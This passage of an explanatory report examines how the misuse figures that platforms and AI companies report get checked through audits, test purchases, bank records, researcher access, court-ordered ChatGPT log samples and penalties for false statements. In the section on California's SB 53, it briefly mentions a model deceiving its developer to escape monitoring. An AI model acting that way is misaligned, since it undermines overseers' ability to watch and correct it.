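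More inspections by the regulator did not have the same effect. In another part of the project, the team roughly doubled government inspections to four per plant a year. According to preliminary results in the project's report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

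Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new audit rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that the effects could fade after two years, for example if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted two of the four parts. In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks, but their plan left out the accuracy pay. The High Court also had to agree, which took until 2015. Software then began assigning auditors at random across the state, and plants paid a fixed price for their audits.

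In 2019 the backchecks had still not begun, and board officials were reading the audit reports themselves. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thought a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay. J-PAL writes that the board "integrated the tested reforms" into its strategy, which makes the adoption sound more complete than it was.

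Random assignment continued for at least several years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the board would allot auditors "through randomization" that year. The *environmental audit guide* from ATIRA, which carries out these audits, says the board assigns the clients and sets the charges. It also says the number of clients each auditor gets depends partly on the auditor's quality and integrity, which could give auditors some of the incentive that the accuracy pay did. The audit scheme itself is still running. The board has renewed one engineering college's auditor status for 2026–27, according to A.D. Patel Institute of Technology's *Environment Audit Cell*.

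India's national auditor examined audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019, after the reform, and published its criticisms in 2022. Some air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from monitors installed at the plants. Only six of the reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. The public could not see any of the reports.

A mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day. Backchecks soon after each audit would have made it easier to tell whether an auditor had lied. The national auditor also looked at power stations, refineries and other large plants, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized ones. Still, nobody has tested what random assignment and set fees, the two parts that Gujarat kept, achieve without the other two.

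In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and let the central government set guidelines for their fees. The rules also mention audits that a company arranges for itself, so some audits may not be randomly assigned.

### EY's review of Meta

Meta announced in August 2020 that it would have its Community Standards Enforcement Report independently checked. It invited bids and selected the accounting firm EY that November, according to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023). Between October 2021 and March 2022, EY tested the figures for the last quarter of 2021. As the client, Meta presumably paid for the work.

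Sarang (2020), a program manager at Meta, wrote in an update to *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that the company had walked EY through its systems and given it the data and evidence the auditor asked for. Sarang reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY concluded Meta had calculated its metrics fairly and that the company's internal controls were working.

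This check was worth having because Meta's figures pass through several systems, any of which could drop or double-count posts. Meta (2022) says it guards against this by computing each metric at least twice, the second time with separate scripts. But Meta writes and runs both calculations, so the same mistake in the input data could affect both.

EY's opinion was about calculation, and prevalence depends just as much on how reviewers label the posts in the sample. Suppose Meta's reviewers look at 100,000 views and label 50 of them as violations, a prevalence of 0.05%. An auditor who checks the calculation will confirm the 0.05%. An auditor who has independent reviewers relabel a random 20,000 of those views might find 15 violations where Meta's reviewers found 10, which would suggest a prevalence of 0.075%. (With so few violations, the auditor would need to relabel more views to be sure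 of the size of the error.)

The second auditor would be doing a backcheck. Changes to Meta's review process raised Instagram's nudity figures in late 2025, and an auditor who checked only the calculation could have approved the figures both before and after the increase.

EY also noted that when Meta changes its definitions or methods, any effect appears in the figures for that period, so audited figures from different periods may not be comparable.

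### Accreditation and missed bots

The US television and advertising industries set up the Media Rating Council in the 1960s, after Congress held hearings on unreliable audience ratings. A company that wants its audience or ad figures accredited pays for the audit, but the Council chooses an accounting firm to carry it out and then decides whether to grant accreditation. The Council's members include both buyers of ads, who lose money if a count is too high, and sellers, who lose money if it is too low.

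The Council has been willing to act against a very large company. In 2021 it suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after finding that Nielsen had undercounted viewers during the pandemic. The television networks had complained loudly, because a low count reduced what they could charge for ads. Websites have no such reason to complain when bots inflate their audience counts.

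Accreditation shows that a company follows the Council's standards, but it is not a measured error rate. Advertisers pay firms such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and HUMAN Security to detect fake traffic, and all three have held the Council's accreditation. In March 2025 Adalytics, which researches online advertising, reported that ads from well-known brands had still been shown to bots on pages where these firms' tools were in use.

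Adalytics relied on bots whose operators had kept records of the pages they visited, so it knew that no person had seen the ads. Google's staff did not have this certainty about clicks in 2006. But the bots in the test were not a random sample of all bots, so the results can't be used to estimate how much fake traffic the tools miss overall.

DoubleVerify called the findings misleading and sued Adalytics for defamation in May 2025. It said it removes many bot views after an ad loads, so advertisers don't pay for them, and that Adalytics could not see this step from outside. Both companies could be right about what they observed, since an ad can be shown to a bot and later removed from the bill. Advertisers could settle much of the dispute by comparing the bots' records with their own invoices.

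### Yearly audits under EU law

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company selects the auditor. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

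These safeguards resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where the limit was three years instead of ten. They may work better with large accounting firms, which have more to lose from a scandal than a small firm selling cheap pollution reports. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have better incentives in a market with a few big firms, but add that recent US history suggests these incentives are not enough to keep reports reliably accurate without oversight.

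The auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The law entitles them to access the company's data and premises, so they could repeat some of its measurements, but Article 37 doesn't require them to do so on a random sample. Auditors can find that a company has met many of these duties without anyone having checked its misuse figures.

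Facebook and Instagram have been subject to the audit requirement since 2023. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found, through its own investigation, that Meta had not properly assessed the risk from scam ads. The auditors may have raised the problem too.

The table compares the arrangements by who chose and paid the auditor and how far the auditor went.

| Audit | Auditor chosen by | Paid by | What was checked |
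|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Pollution readings, with no backchecks |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Pollution readings, 20% of them repeated |
| Gujarat, since 2015 | Regulator, at random | Plant, at a set price | Pollution readings, with no backchecks by 2019 |
| EY's review of Meta | Meta | Presumably Meta | Calculations and internal controls |
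| Media Rating Council | The Council | Company seeking accreditation | Methods and procedures, against industry standards |
| EU audits | Company | Company | Legal duties, with no repeat measurements required |

### ChatGPT and the audit duty

These rules now cover ChatGPT, at least in part. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so no yearly audit of ChatGPT has been due yet.

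It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations don't involve a web search. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a fraudulent message, for example, may not use search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function anyway, because the law requires companies to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the designated service. If the Commission accepts that argument, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of ordinary conversations, and its auditor would have to examine that assessment. If it doesn't, the audits could leave out most of the misuse described in OpenAI's case reports.

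The designation also covers OpenAI's new advertising business. OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would sell ads in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to account for these ads in its risk assessment and publish them in a searchable collection. It will also have to let approved researchers see data, so the auditor it hires won't be the only outsider with access.

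## Measuring harm without relying on the company

Auditors work from a company's own records. Outsiders can also collect their own evidence, for instance by posing as customers or asking banks where fraud victims met the fraudsters.

### Test purchases

In November 2025, Horwitz (2025), a Reuters reporter, bought ads on Facebook and Instagram asking people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He gave his real name and told three ad agencies, two of them certified Meta partners, that he wanted to run ads Meta bans. None objected. They charged $30 or less to open an account, plus a slightly higher commission, and took payment in cryptocurrency.

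The ads ran for a week and, by Meta's count, reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Dozens of people responded, and Horwitz told them the offer was a test. Meta's software had suggested ten other versions of the ad, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

Horwitz had also tried advertising without a protected account, and Meta's systems had shut down the flagged ads immediately. At least two of the agencies he used were renting out accounts from Meta's big Chinese agencies, whose flagged ads stay up until a person reviews them. The test showed that a stranger could get this protection for about $30. Meta then deleted its public directory of partners and said it was reviewing the program.

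A test like this estimates the share of the tester's own violating ads that get through, which is one minus recall on those ads. The estimate is very rough when there are only a few ads. If a tester places three ads and all three run, the true share that gets through could be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three would still run about one time in 20. If 150 of 200 ads run, the share is probably between 69% and 81%.

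The method's main bias is that test ads might not resemble real scams, even if there are 200 of them. Horwitz looked for agencies that offered ways around Meta's rules, which made success more likely. He also avoided false claims, so his ads may have been harder to recognize as scams than most. Running more test ads wouldn't show how many real scam ads there are, either.

Paired tests can reveal more than single ones. Reuters submitted the same kind of ad in Britain and Australia without ticking the box that declares an ad to be for financial services. Meta ran the ad in Britain, where it faces no fine for scam ads, but blocked it in Australia, where it can be fined up to A$50 million. One ad in each country is weak evidence, but Meta evidently had a way to recognize undeclared financial ads, and in Britain it either didn't use it or didn't act on the result.

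People can test a chatbot the same way, by asking it to write a scam message. If it complies, they have shown that its safeguards can fail, but not how many customers make such requests.

### Victims' records

British banks keep records of scams because victims ask them for refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees payments in Britain, required the 14 largest banking groups to report where these scams began. The records cover authorized push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The regulator's *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024) reports that 54% of the cases in 2023 began on Meta's apps.

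The regulator says people are more likely to report a fraud to their bank than to the police. When they do, bank staff ask how the fraudster made contact and record the answer. Most of the banks enter their cases in a shared system, which helps them stop the money before the fraudster withdraws it. The regulator used only cases that the banks had investigated, confirmed and closed. Meta did not supply or select any of the data.

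The 54% is a share of cases, although Horwitz's article gives it as a share of losses. Meta's share of the money lost was 18%. The averages in the table are calculated from the regulator's totals.

| Where the scam began | Cases | Share of cases | Share of money lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's apps | 119,338 | 54% | 18% | £525 |
| Phone calls and texts | 26,975 | 12% | 31% | £3,975 |
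| Email | 3,955 | 2% | 10% | £8,850 |
| Unknown | 19,552 | 9% | 16% | £2,856 |
| All sources | 222,534 | 100% | 100% | £1,530 |

Many of the cases on Meta's apps were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive. Scammers who phone people and pretend to be the police or a bank find fewer victims but take far more from each.

The data are biased mainly because they depend on what victims notice, remember and report. Someone who met a fraudster on a dating site and then moved to WhatsApp may name only WhatsApp. The figures leave out card payments and victims who never contacted their bank. They include free listings on Facebook Marketplace and messages on WhatsApp, so they can't be compared directly with Meta's internal estimates for scam ads. They also don't show that Meta's apps are riskier per user, since an app with more users will tend to have more victims.

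Still, the records showed how often people who lost money had met the fraudster on Meta's apps, which Meta's removal counts could not measure. In the records, more romance scams began on Meta's apps than on all the dating sites combined.

Refund rules can also affect how many scams victims report. Refunds used to depend heavily on the victim's bank. One bank returned 85% of the money its customers lost and another only 24%, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 each. Reported losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* (Seers, 2026). An official at UK Finance, the banks' trade body, said AI was helping fraudsters to manipulate people. But victims also had more reason to report a scam once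 they could expect their money back, so actual losses may have grown by less than 19%.

The regulator said in 2024 that it intended to publish the figures for platforms every year. Its February 2026 report ranks banks, not platforms.

Among AI harms, the use of stolen API keys probably leaves the best records, because the customer gets a bill that names the AI company. Hacked companies may file an insurance claim or hire investigators, who sometimes find traces of an AI tool. Banks already record frauds that involve chatbots, but they would struggle to count them separately, since victims rarely know when a model was involved. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may leave no record unless the user seeks help. Grok's images on X were easier for outsiders to measure than most harms, because they were public.

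### Researchers' access to company data

Researchers can study harms that leave no public trace if a company gives them data, but they then depend on what it provides. In 2018 two American academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, founded Social Science One to give researchers access to Facebook's data. In 2020 Facebook used the project to release data on about 38 million shared links, adding random noise to protect users' privacy.

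In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that data Facebook had given researchers did not match the company's published report on its most viewed posts. Facebook had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. It blamed a technical error and apologized. Researchers had been using the data for more than a year by then.

An error like this can badly distort a measure of harm. Suppose false stories made up 2% of the links seen by users with clear political leanings and 0.5% of those seen by everyone else. If both groups saw the same total number of links, the true share would be 1.25%, but the dataset would show 2%. Neither the added noise nor a larger sample of the same users would reveal the problem.

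Facebook cooperated more closely with academics on its studies of the 2020 US election. Seventeen outside researchers designed experiments with Meta's staff, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what went into the papers. Meta's staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, users who had agreed to take part saw posts in chronological order for about three months, instead of ranked by Facebook's algorithm. They spent less time on Facebook and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

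Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous, but in *Science* in 2023 he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future work. The academics could choose their questions, but they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and what was possible.

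A later dispute showed why this matters. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment's comparison group, which kept the algorithm, was therefore seeing fewer untrustworthy posts than usual. As a hypothetical example, if such posts made up 2% of the algorithm's feed normally, 1% during the emergency and 1.5% of a chronological feed, a study done during the emergency would find that the algorithm reduced them, although it normally increased them.

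Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of this data from the largest platforms and search engines, even if the company doesn't want to share it. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, their security measures and whether they need the data to study a serious risk in the EU. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can object that this would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

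The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on October 29, 2025, more than three years after the EU passed the law. The first enforcement was over public data. That October, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too hard for researchers to get, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

The right to request data is valuable for measuring misuse because a researcher could ask for a random sample that includes activity the company never flagged. But the researcher still needs a way to check that nothing is missing from the sample. Giglietto could check only because Facebook had published a second set of figures. With ChatGPT, researchers may also have to argue over whether the right covers conversations that don't involve a web search.

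### Conversations from volunteers

People can also give researchers their own chatbot conversations. To build the WildChat dataset, released in 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues set up a website that offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. They gathered about a million conversations. At least one of two automated tools flagged roughly 10% of the users' messages as toxic, a category that includes sexual and abusive language. OpenAI had no part in choosing the conversations, and other researchers could reread them and apply their own definitions.

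The main bias in the 10% figure comes from who takes part, so the figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. WildChat did not require an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names.

If researchers instead ask people for their existing chat histories, they will probably underestimate misuse, because misusers are less likely to agree. Suppose they invite 10,000 users, of whom 100 have misused a chatbot. If 20% of the others agree but only 2% of the misusers do, the researchers receive histories from 1,980 ordinary users and two misusers. They would estimate that 0.1% of users misuse the chatbot, instead of 1%. Donated histories are better suited to studying harms that users want studied, such as emotional dependence.

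### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to hand over conversations without the consent of the company or its users. The New York Times filed a copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles without permission, and other news publishers also sued. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. To answer it, the publishers needed a sample of what users actually received, which is also what anyone measuring misuse needs.

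The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that this would cost too much and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random but left out business, education and API customers. The sample therefore could not show what those customers do, however large it was.

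OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers' own expert expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of them, or 200 to 1,200, to be relevant. Nearly all the chats given to the publishers' lawyers would therefore come from people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

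This would have exposed far fewer users, many of whom had presumably told ChatGPT things they wanted to keep private. But the publishers would have seen only what OpenAI's search found, and couldn't have measured what share of the relevant conversations it missed. Another reason for a large sample was that relevant conversations were rare. At the low end of the expert's range, a sample of 10,000 conversations would probably have contained none.

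Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a court order restricts who can see it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found similar rates, such as 0.00011% for The Times and the Daily News group. If the sample is sound, a count of 24 is consistent with an expected number between about 15 and 36. Even 36 is far below the minimum of 200 that the publishers' expert had estimated, though that estimate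 covered any relevant conversation, not just exact copying.

The publishers' experts also tried to make the models copy articles. OpenAI says the experts sent more than 250 million prompts and got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles in the case. Those prompts help show what the models can do, while the sample shows what ordinary users received.

The publishers say the sample is unsound, and in July they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The Times sued, and kept deleting them after Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. More than a million of the conversations selected for the sample were among those lost, so OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say this left the sample with too few conversations in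 which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, where they would expect to find more of their work.

OpenAI's first version of the sample was also hard to use, because OpenAI had run the conversations through an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions, more than 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

The replacements alone probably can't explain such a low count. The publishers put them at about 10% of the sample, or two million conversations. If the conversations they replaced had contained copying ten times as often as the rest, the total would have been about 46 cases instead of 24. The billions of deleted conversations are a bigger unknown. If people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, even a perfectly random sample of the remaining chats would understate how often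 copying happened.

The court had a way to test for this. Its protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the publishers' cases, required OpenAI to draw a test sample and a control sample of five million rows each and search both for the publishers' names, their web addresses and the word "paywall". The sampling parameters came from a music publisher's case against Anthropic. The publishers' July filing discusses a search of this kind, but the result is redacted in the public version.

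The publishers also say that OpenAI told the court such a search would require a costly new system when it already had 78 million de-identified conversations it could search. OpenAI told the court that those conversations came from the same pool as the 20 million. If the publishers are right, OpenAI could have measured the copying much earlier and with a larger sample.

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide central parts of the case without a trial. The publishers held back their claims about ChatGPT's answers until the court rules on their request for sanctions. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the 24 cases again in an October filing. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that Stein had not ruled by November 2.

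## Penalties for false figures and protection for insiders

A company that cared only about money would publish a false misuse figure if it expected to gain more from the lie than to lose in penalties. Suppose an honest figure would cost it $50 million in lost sales, and a false one has a 10% chance of discovery. Honesty then pays only if the penalty is more than $500 million:

penalty needed = gain from the false figure ÷ chance of discovery

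Regulators have usually fined companies far less than that for bad reporting.

### Fines for inaccurate reports

Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to publish the number of complaints they received about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported 1,704, YouTube about 215,000 and Twitter about 265,000. Facebook's users could complain through the ordinary button for reporting a post or through a special form for the Act, which was harder to find, but Facebook counted only complaints made through the form.

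In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million after finding that the company's report left out many complaints about illegal content and so gave the public a distorted picture of how much there was. Facebook said that its report complied with the law and that the law was unclear. Its count may have been accurate under its own definition of a complaint, in which case the office in effect fined Facebook for how it defined a complaint.

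Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked TikTok how many people used its parental controls, Family Pairing, so that it could publish the answer in a report on how video apps protect children. TikTok supplied data in September 2023, told Ofcom in December that the data was wrong, and did not provide accurate figures until March 2024. Ofcom had to leave the figures out of its report. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million and criticized the company's weak checks and slowness to admit the error. TikTok blamed a technical problem.

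Companies still have reason to report their own errors, even though TikTok reported the one it was fined for. Ofcom could have learned of that error some other way, and a company that hid one would presumably face a larger fine. Under Britain's newer Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing to answer its requests for information properly.

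### New Mexico's child safety case

US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but not for what the companies themselves say. New Mexico sued Meta twice under the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, over Meta's own statements and conduct.

According to PBS, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reported that Meta's lawyers had argued that the company continuously improves safety.

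The jury had to count violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court (2026) told jurors to work out how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. MLex reported that the jury found 37,500 violations for deceptive practices and another 37,500 for "unconscionable" ones, which take unfair advantage of people. At the maximum penalty, the total was $375 million.

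In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the harm to young people. Fortune (2026) compared the total of $942 million with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The total equals about six days of that profit. Meta's shares fell by less than half a percent after the August ruling.

### How a second jury counted 43.9 million violations

New Mexico's other lawsuit, from 2021, grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. It also covered Facebook's statements about moderation. On September 25, 2026, a jury found 26 of 29 public statements willfully deceptive. Jurors found willful violations in all five subjects listed in *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026): users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and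 the investigation Facebook promised after the scandal.

This jury counted potential audiences. As Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, explains, it assigned 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, to each of 11 statements that had appeared in major news outlets. To each of the 15 that Meta had made through its own channels, such as its newsroom and earnings calls, it assigned 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020:

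(11 × 2,100,000) + (15 × 1,386,648) = 43,899,720

The total counts every resident, including infants, as misled by all 11 statements in the news. If 1% of the potential audience saw each statement, there would be about 439,000 violations, and the maximum penalty would fall from $219.5 billion to $2.2 billion.

On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The penalty grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). That adds about $3.75 billion a year if the interest is simple. Mathew has not yet decided whether to order changes to Meta's conduct.

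The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that only a penalty large enough to affect Meta's share price would change the company's behavior. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that the shares were up 2% after the announcement. Investors may have expected an appeal court to cut the penalty, or they may have been reacting to the prospect of Meta's earnings report, which was due that afternoon.

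### What the jury decided about moderation

Facebook had said publicly that posts that break its rules must come down without exception. The state contrasted this with an internal list of accounts whose posts got special review under a program called cross-check. Zuckerberg strongly disputed that the list undercut the public statements (Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*). The company's longtime head of content policy testified that leaving some violating posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing an acceptable post from a high-profile account (Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*).

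That may be a sensible policy, since wrongly removing a politician's post can do real damage. But a company that follows it can't also say it treats every account alike.

Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told* reports a former employee's testimony that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened Facebook's promised investigation of other apps. If so, the number of bad apps Facebook found would be a poor estimate of how many there were.

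Meta did win on some claims about moderation. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reported that jurors found the state had not proved that Facebook lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. The jury also found violations on misinformation, so it must have distinguished between individual statements on that subject.

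Meta's lawyer Dane Butswinkas told jurors that Facebook protects users from 99% of the content that breaks its standards, according to Schuettler (2026), in *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico*. If the 99% was a proactive rate, it left out the posts that Meta never found.

The trial therefore offers only limited evidence that consumer law can police misuse statistics. The state could use a single internal list to disprove a promise to treat everyone equally. But disproving a removal rate would have required a reliable estimate of what Meta had missed, which usually only the company can make.

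### The appeal

Meta says it is confident it will win on appeal. It argues that it has a free-speech right to manage its platforms as it sees fit, that it does not sell user data, and that the state's evidence was out of date. It also argues that the Act doesn't cover residents who weren't using Facebook at the time, and that the jury never found that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements or been harmed by them. Meta had told the judge that a penalty above about $3.45 billion would be unjustified.

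The count of violations looks like the weakest part of the judgment. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the most vulnerable issue was whether a violation counts without proof that a particular person saw or relied on a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University saw "a lot of duplicative counting". Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law cautioned that a court won't necessarily overturn the penalty just because of its size, since the Act allows a penalty for each willful violation. If Meta loses in the state courts, it could ask the US Supreme Court to rule that the sum violates the Constitution's limits on excessive fines.

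New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take two to three years. Most other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims in August for about $459 million in total, an average of less than $10 million each.

The table shows how long each company takes to bring in revenue equal to its penalty. It uses Facebook's revenue of $70.7 billion in 2019, TikTok's revenue of roughly $4.6 billion in Britain and the rest of Europe in 2023, and Meta's revenue of about $201 billion in 2025.

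| Penalty | Reason | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | Incomplete count of complaints | €2 million | 17 minutes |
| Ofcom, 2024 | Inaccurate data on parental controls | £1.875 million | 5 hours |
| New Mexico, March 2026 | Child safety statements and practices | $375 million | 16 hours |
| New Mexico, October 2026 | 26 misleading statements | $25 billion | 45 days |

The two smallest penalties are the only ones that regulators imposed specifically for inaccurate reporting. If a false figure had a 10% chance of being discovered, a €2 million fine would deter only a company that stood to gain less than €200,000 from it.

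### Lawsuits over scam ads

On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. California's Santa Clara County had filed a similar suit in May, and the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, had sued in Washington, DC, in April.

Rhode Island alleges that Meta told users it was keeping them safe while it profited from scam ads, and that its AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers make the ads. Stanciuc reports that one ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. Other ads impersonated a senior Bank of America executive to draw people into stock scams on WhatsApp. No court has ruled on the allegations, which rely partly on the internal documents that Reuters obtained. Meta has called Reuters' account of those documents selective and says it fights scams aggressively because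 its users don't want them.

Rhode Island wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers, a court-appointed monitor and the return of Meta's profits from the ads. Meta or the court would have to estimate those profits before Meta could return them. A win for the state could therefore produce a figure that Meta has declined to publish, at least for Rhode Island.

### When it is safer to publish nothing

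Penalties for false statements can lead a company to publish less. Suppose a company honestly estimates that 0.5% of its users commit fraud, and expects publishing the estimate to earn it $1 million in goodwill. Its lawyers see a 2% chance that a better method will later give 0.8% and that a court will then call the first figure misleading and award $500 million. The expected cost of publishing is $10 million, so the company keeps quiet. A larger penalty would make it even less willing to publish.

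A legal duty to publish changes a company's incentives. If staying silent meant a guaranteed $50 million fine, publishing would be cheaper. Protection for honest, well-documented mistakes would also help, because it would reduce the risk of publishing an estimate that later needs correcting.

Most of the statements in New Mexico's second case appear to have been voluntary, since the jury's list includes executives' Facebook posts and remarks at a developer conference. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that their executives should talk less about safety, or replace checkable claims with vague ones. It is too early to tell whether this has happened.

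Liability can also discourage measurement. If Instagram had never surveyed its users about bad experiences, New Mexico would have had no survey results to use in court.

Even a duty to publish can fail if a company can leave the market. Washington State requires companies that sell political ads to keep detailed records that the public can inspect. Facebook announced in 2018 that it would stop selling ads for the state's elections, but some continued to run. In 2022 a judge found that Meta had repeatedly and intentionally broken the law. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, the law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and the court could triple the total for intentional violations. The court did so, bringing the penalty for 822 violations to about $24.7 million. Meta appealed.

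### What California requires of AI companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the closest thing to a reporting duty for AI companies in the United States. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

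SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The reports are exempt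 from the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a company makes them in good faith and with good reason. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes.

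SB 53 does not cover most everyday misuse. If fraudsters used a chatbot to steal $500 from each of 10,000 people, the developer would not have to report it, because the $5 million total is far below the $1 billion threshold and comes from 10,000 separate thefts rather than a single incident. SB 53 also would not punish a developer for publishing a false fraud rate, although a general consumer protection law, like the one New Mexico used, might.

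### Protection for people who report problems

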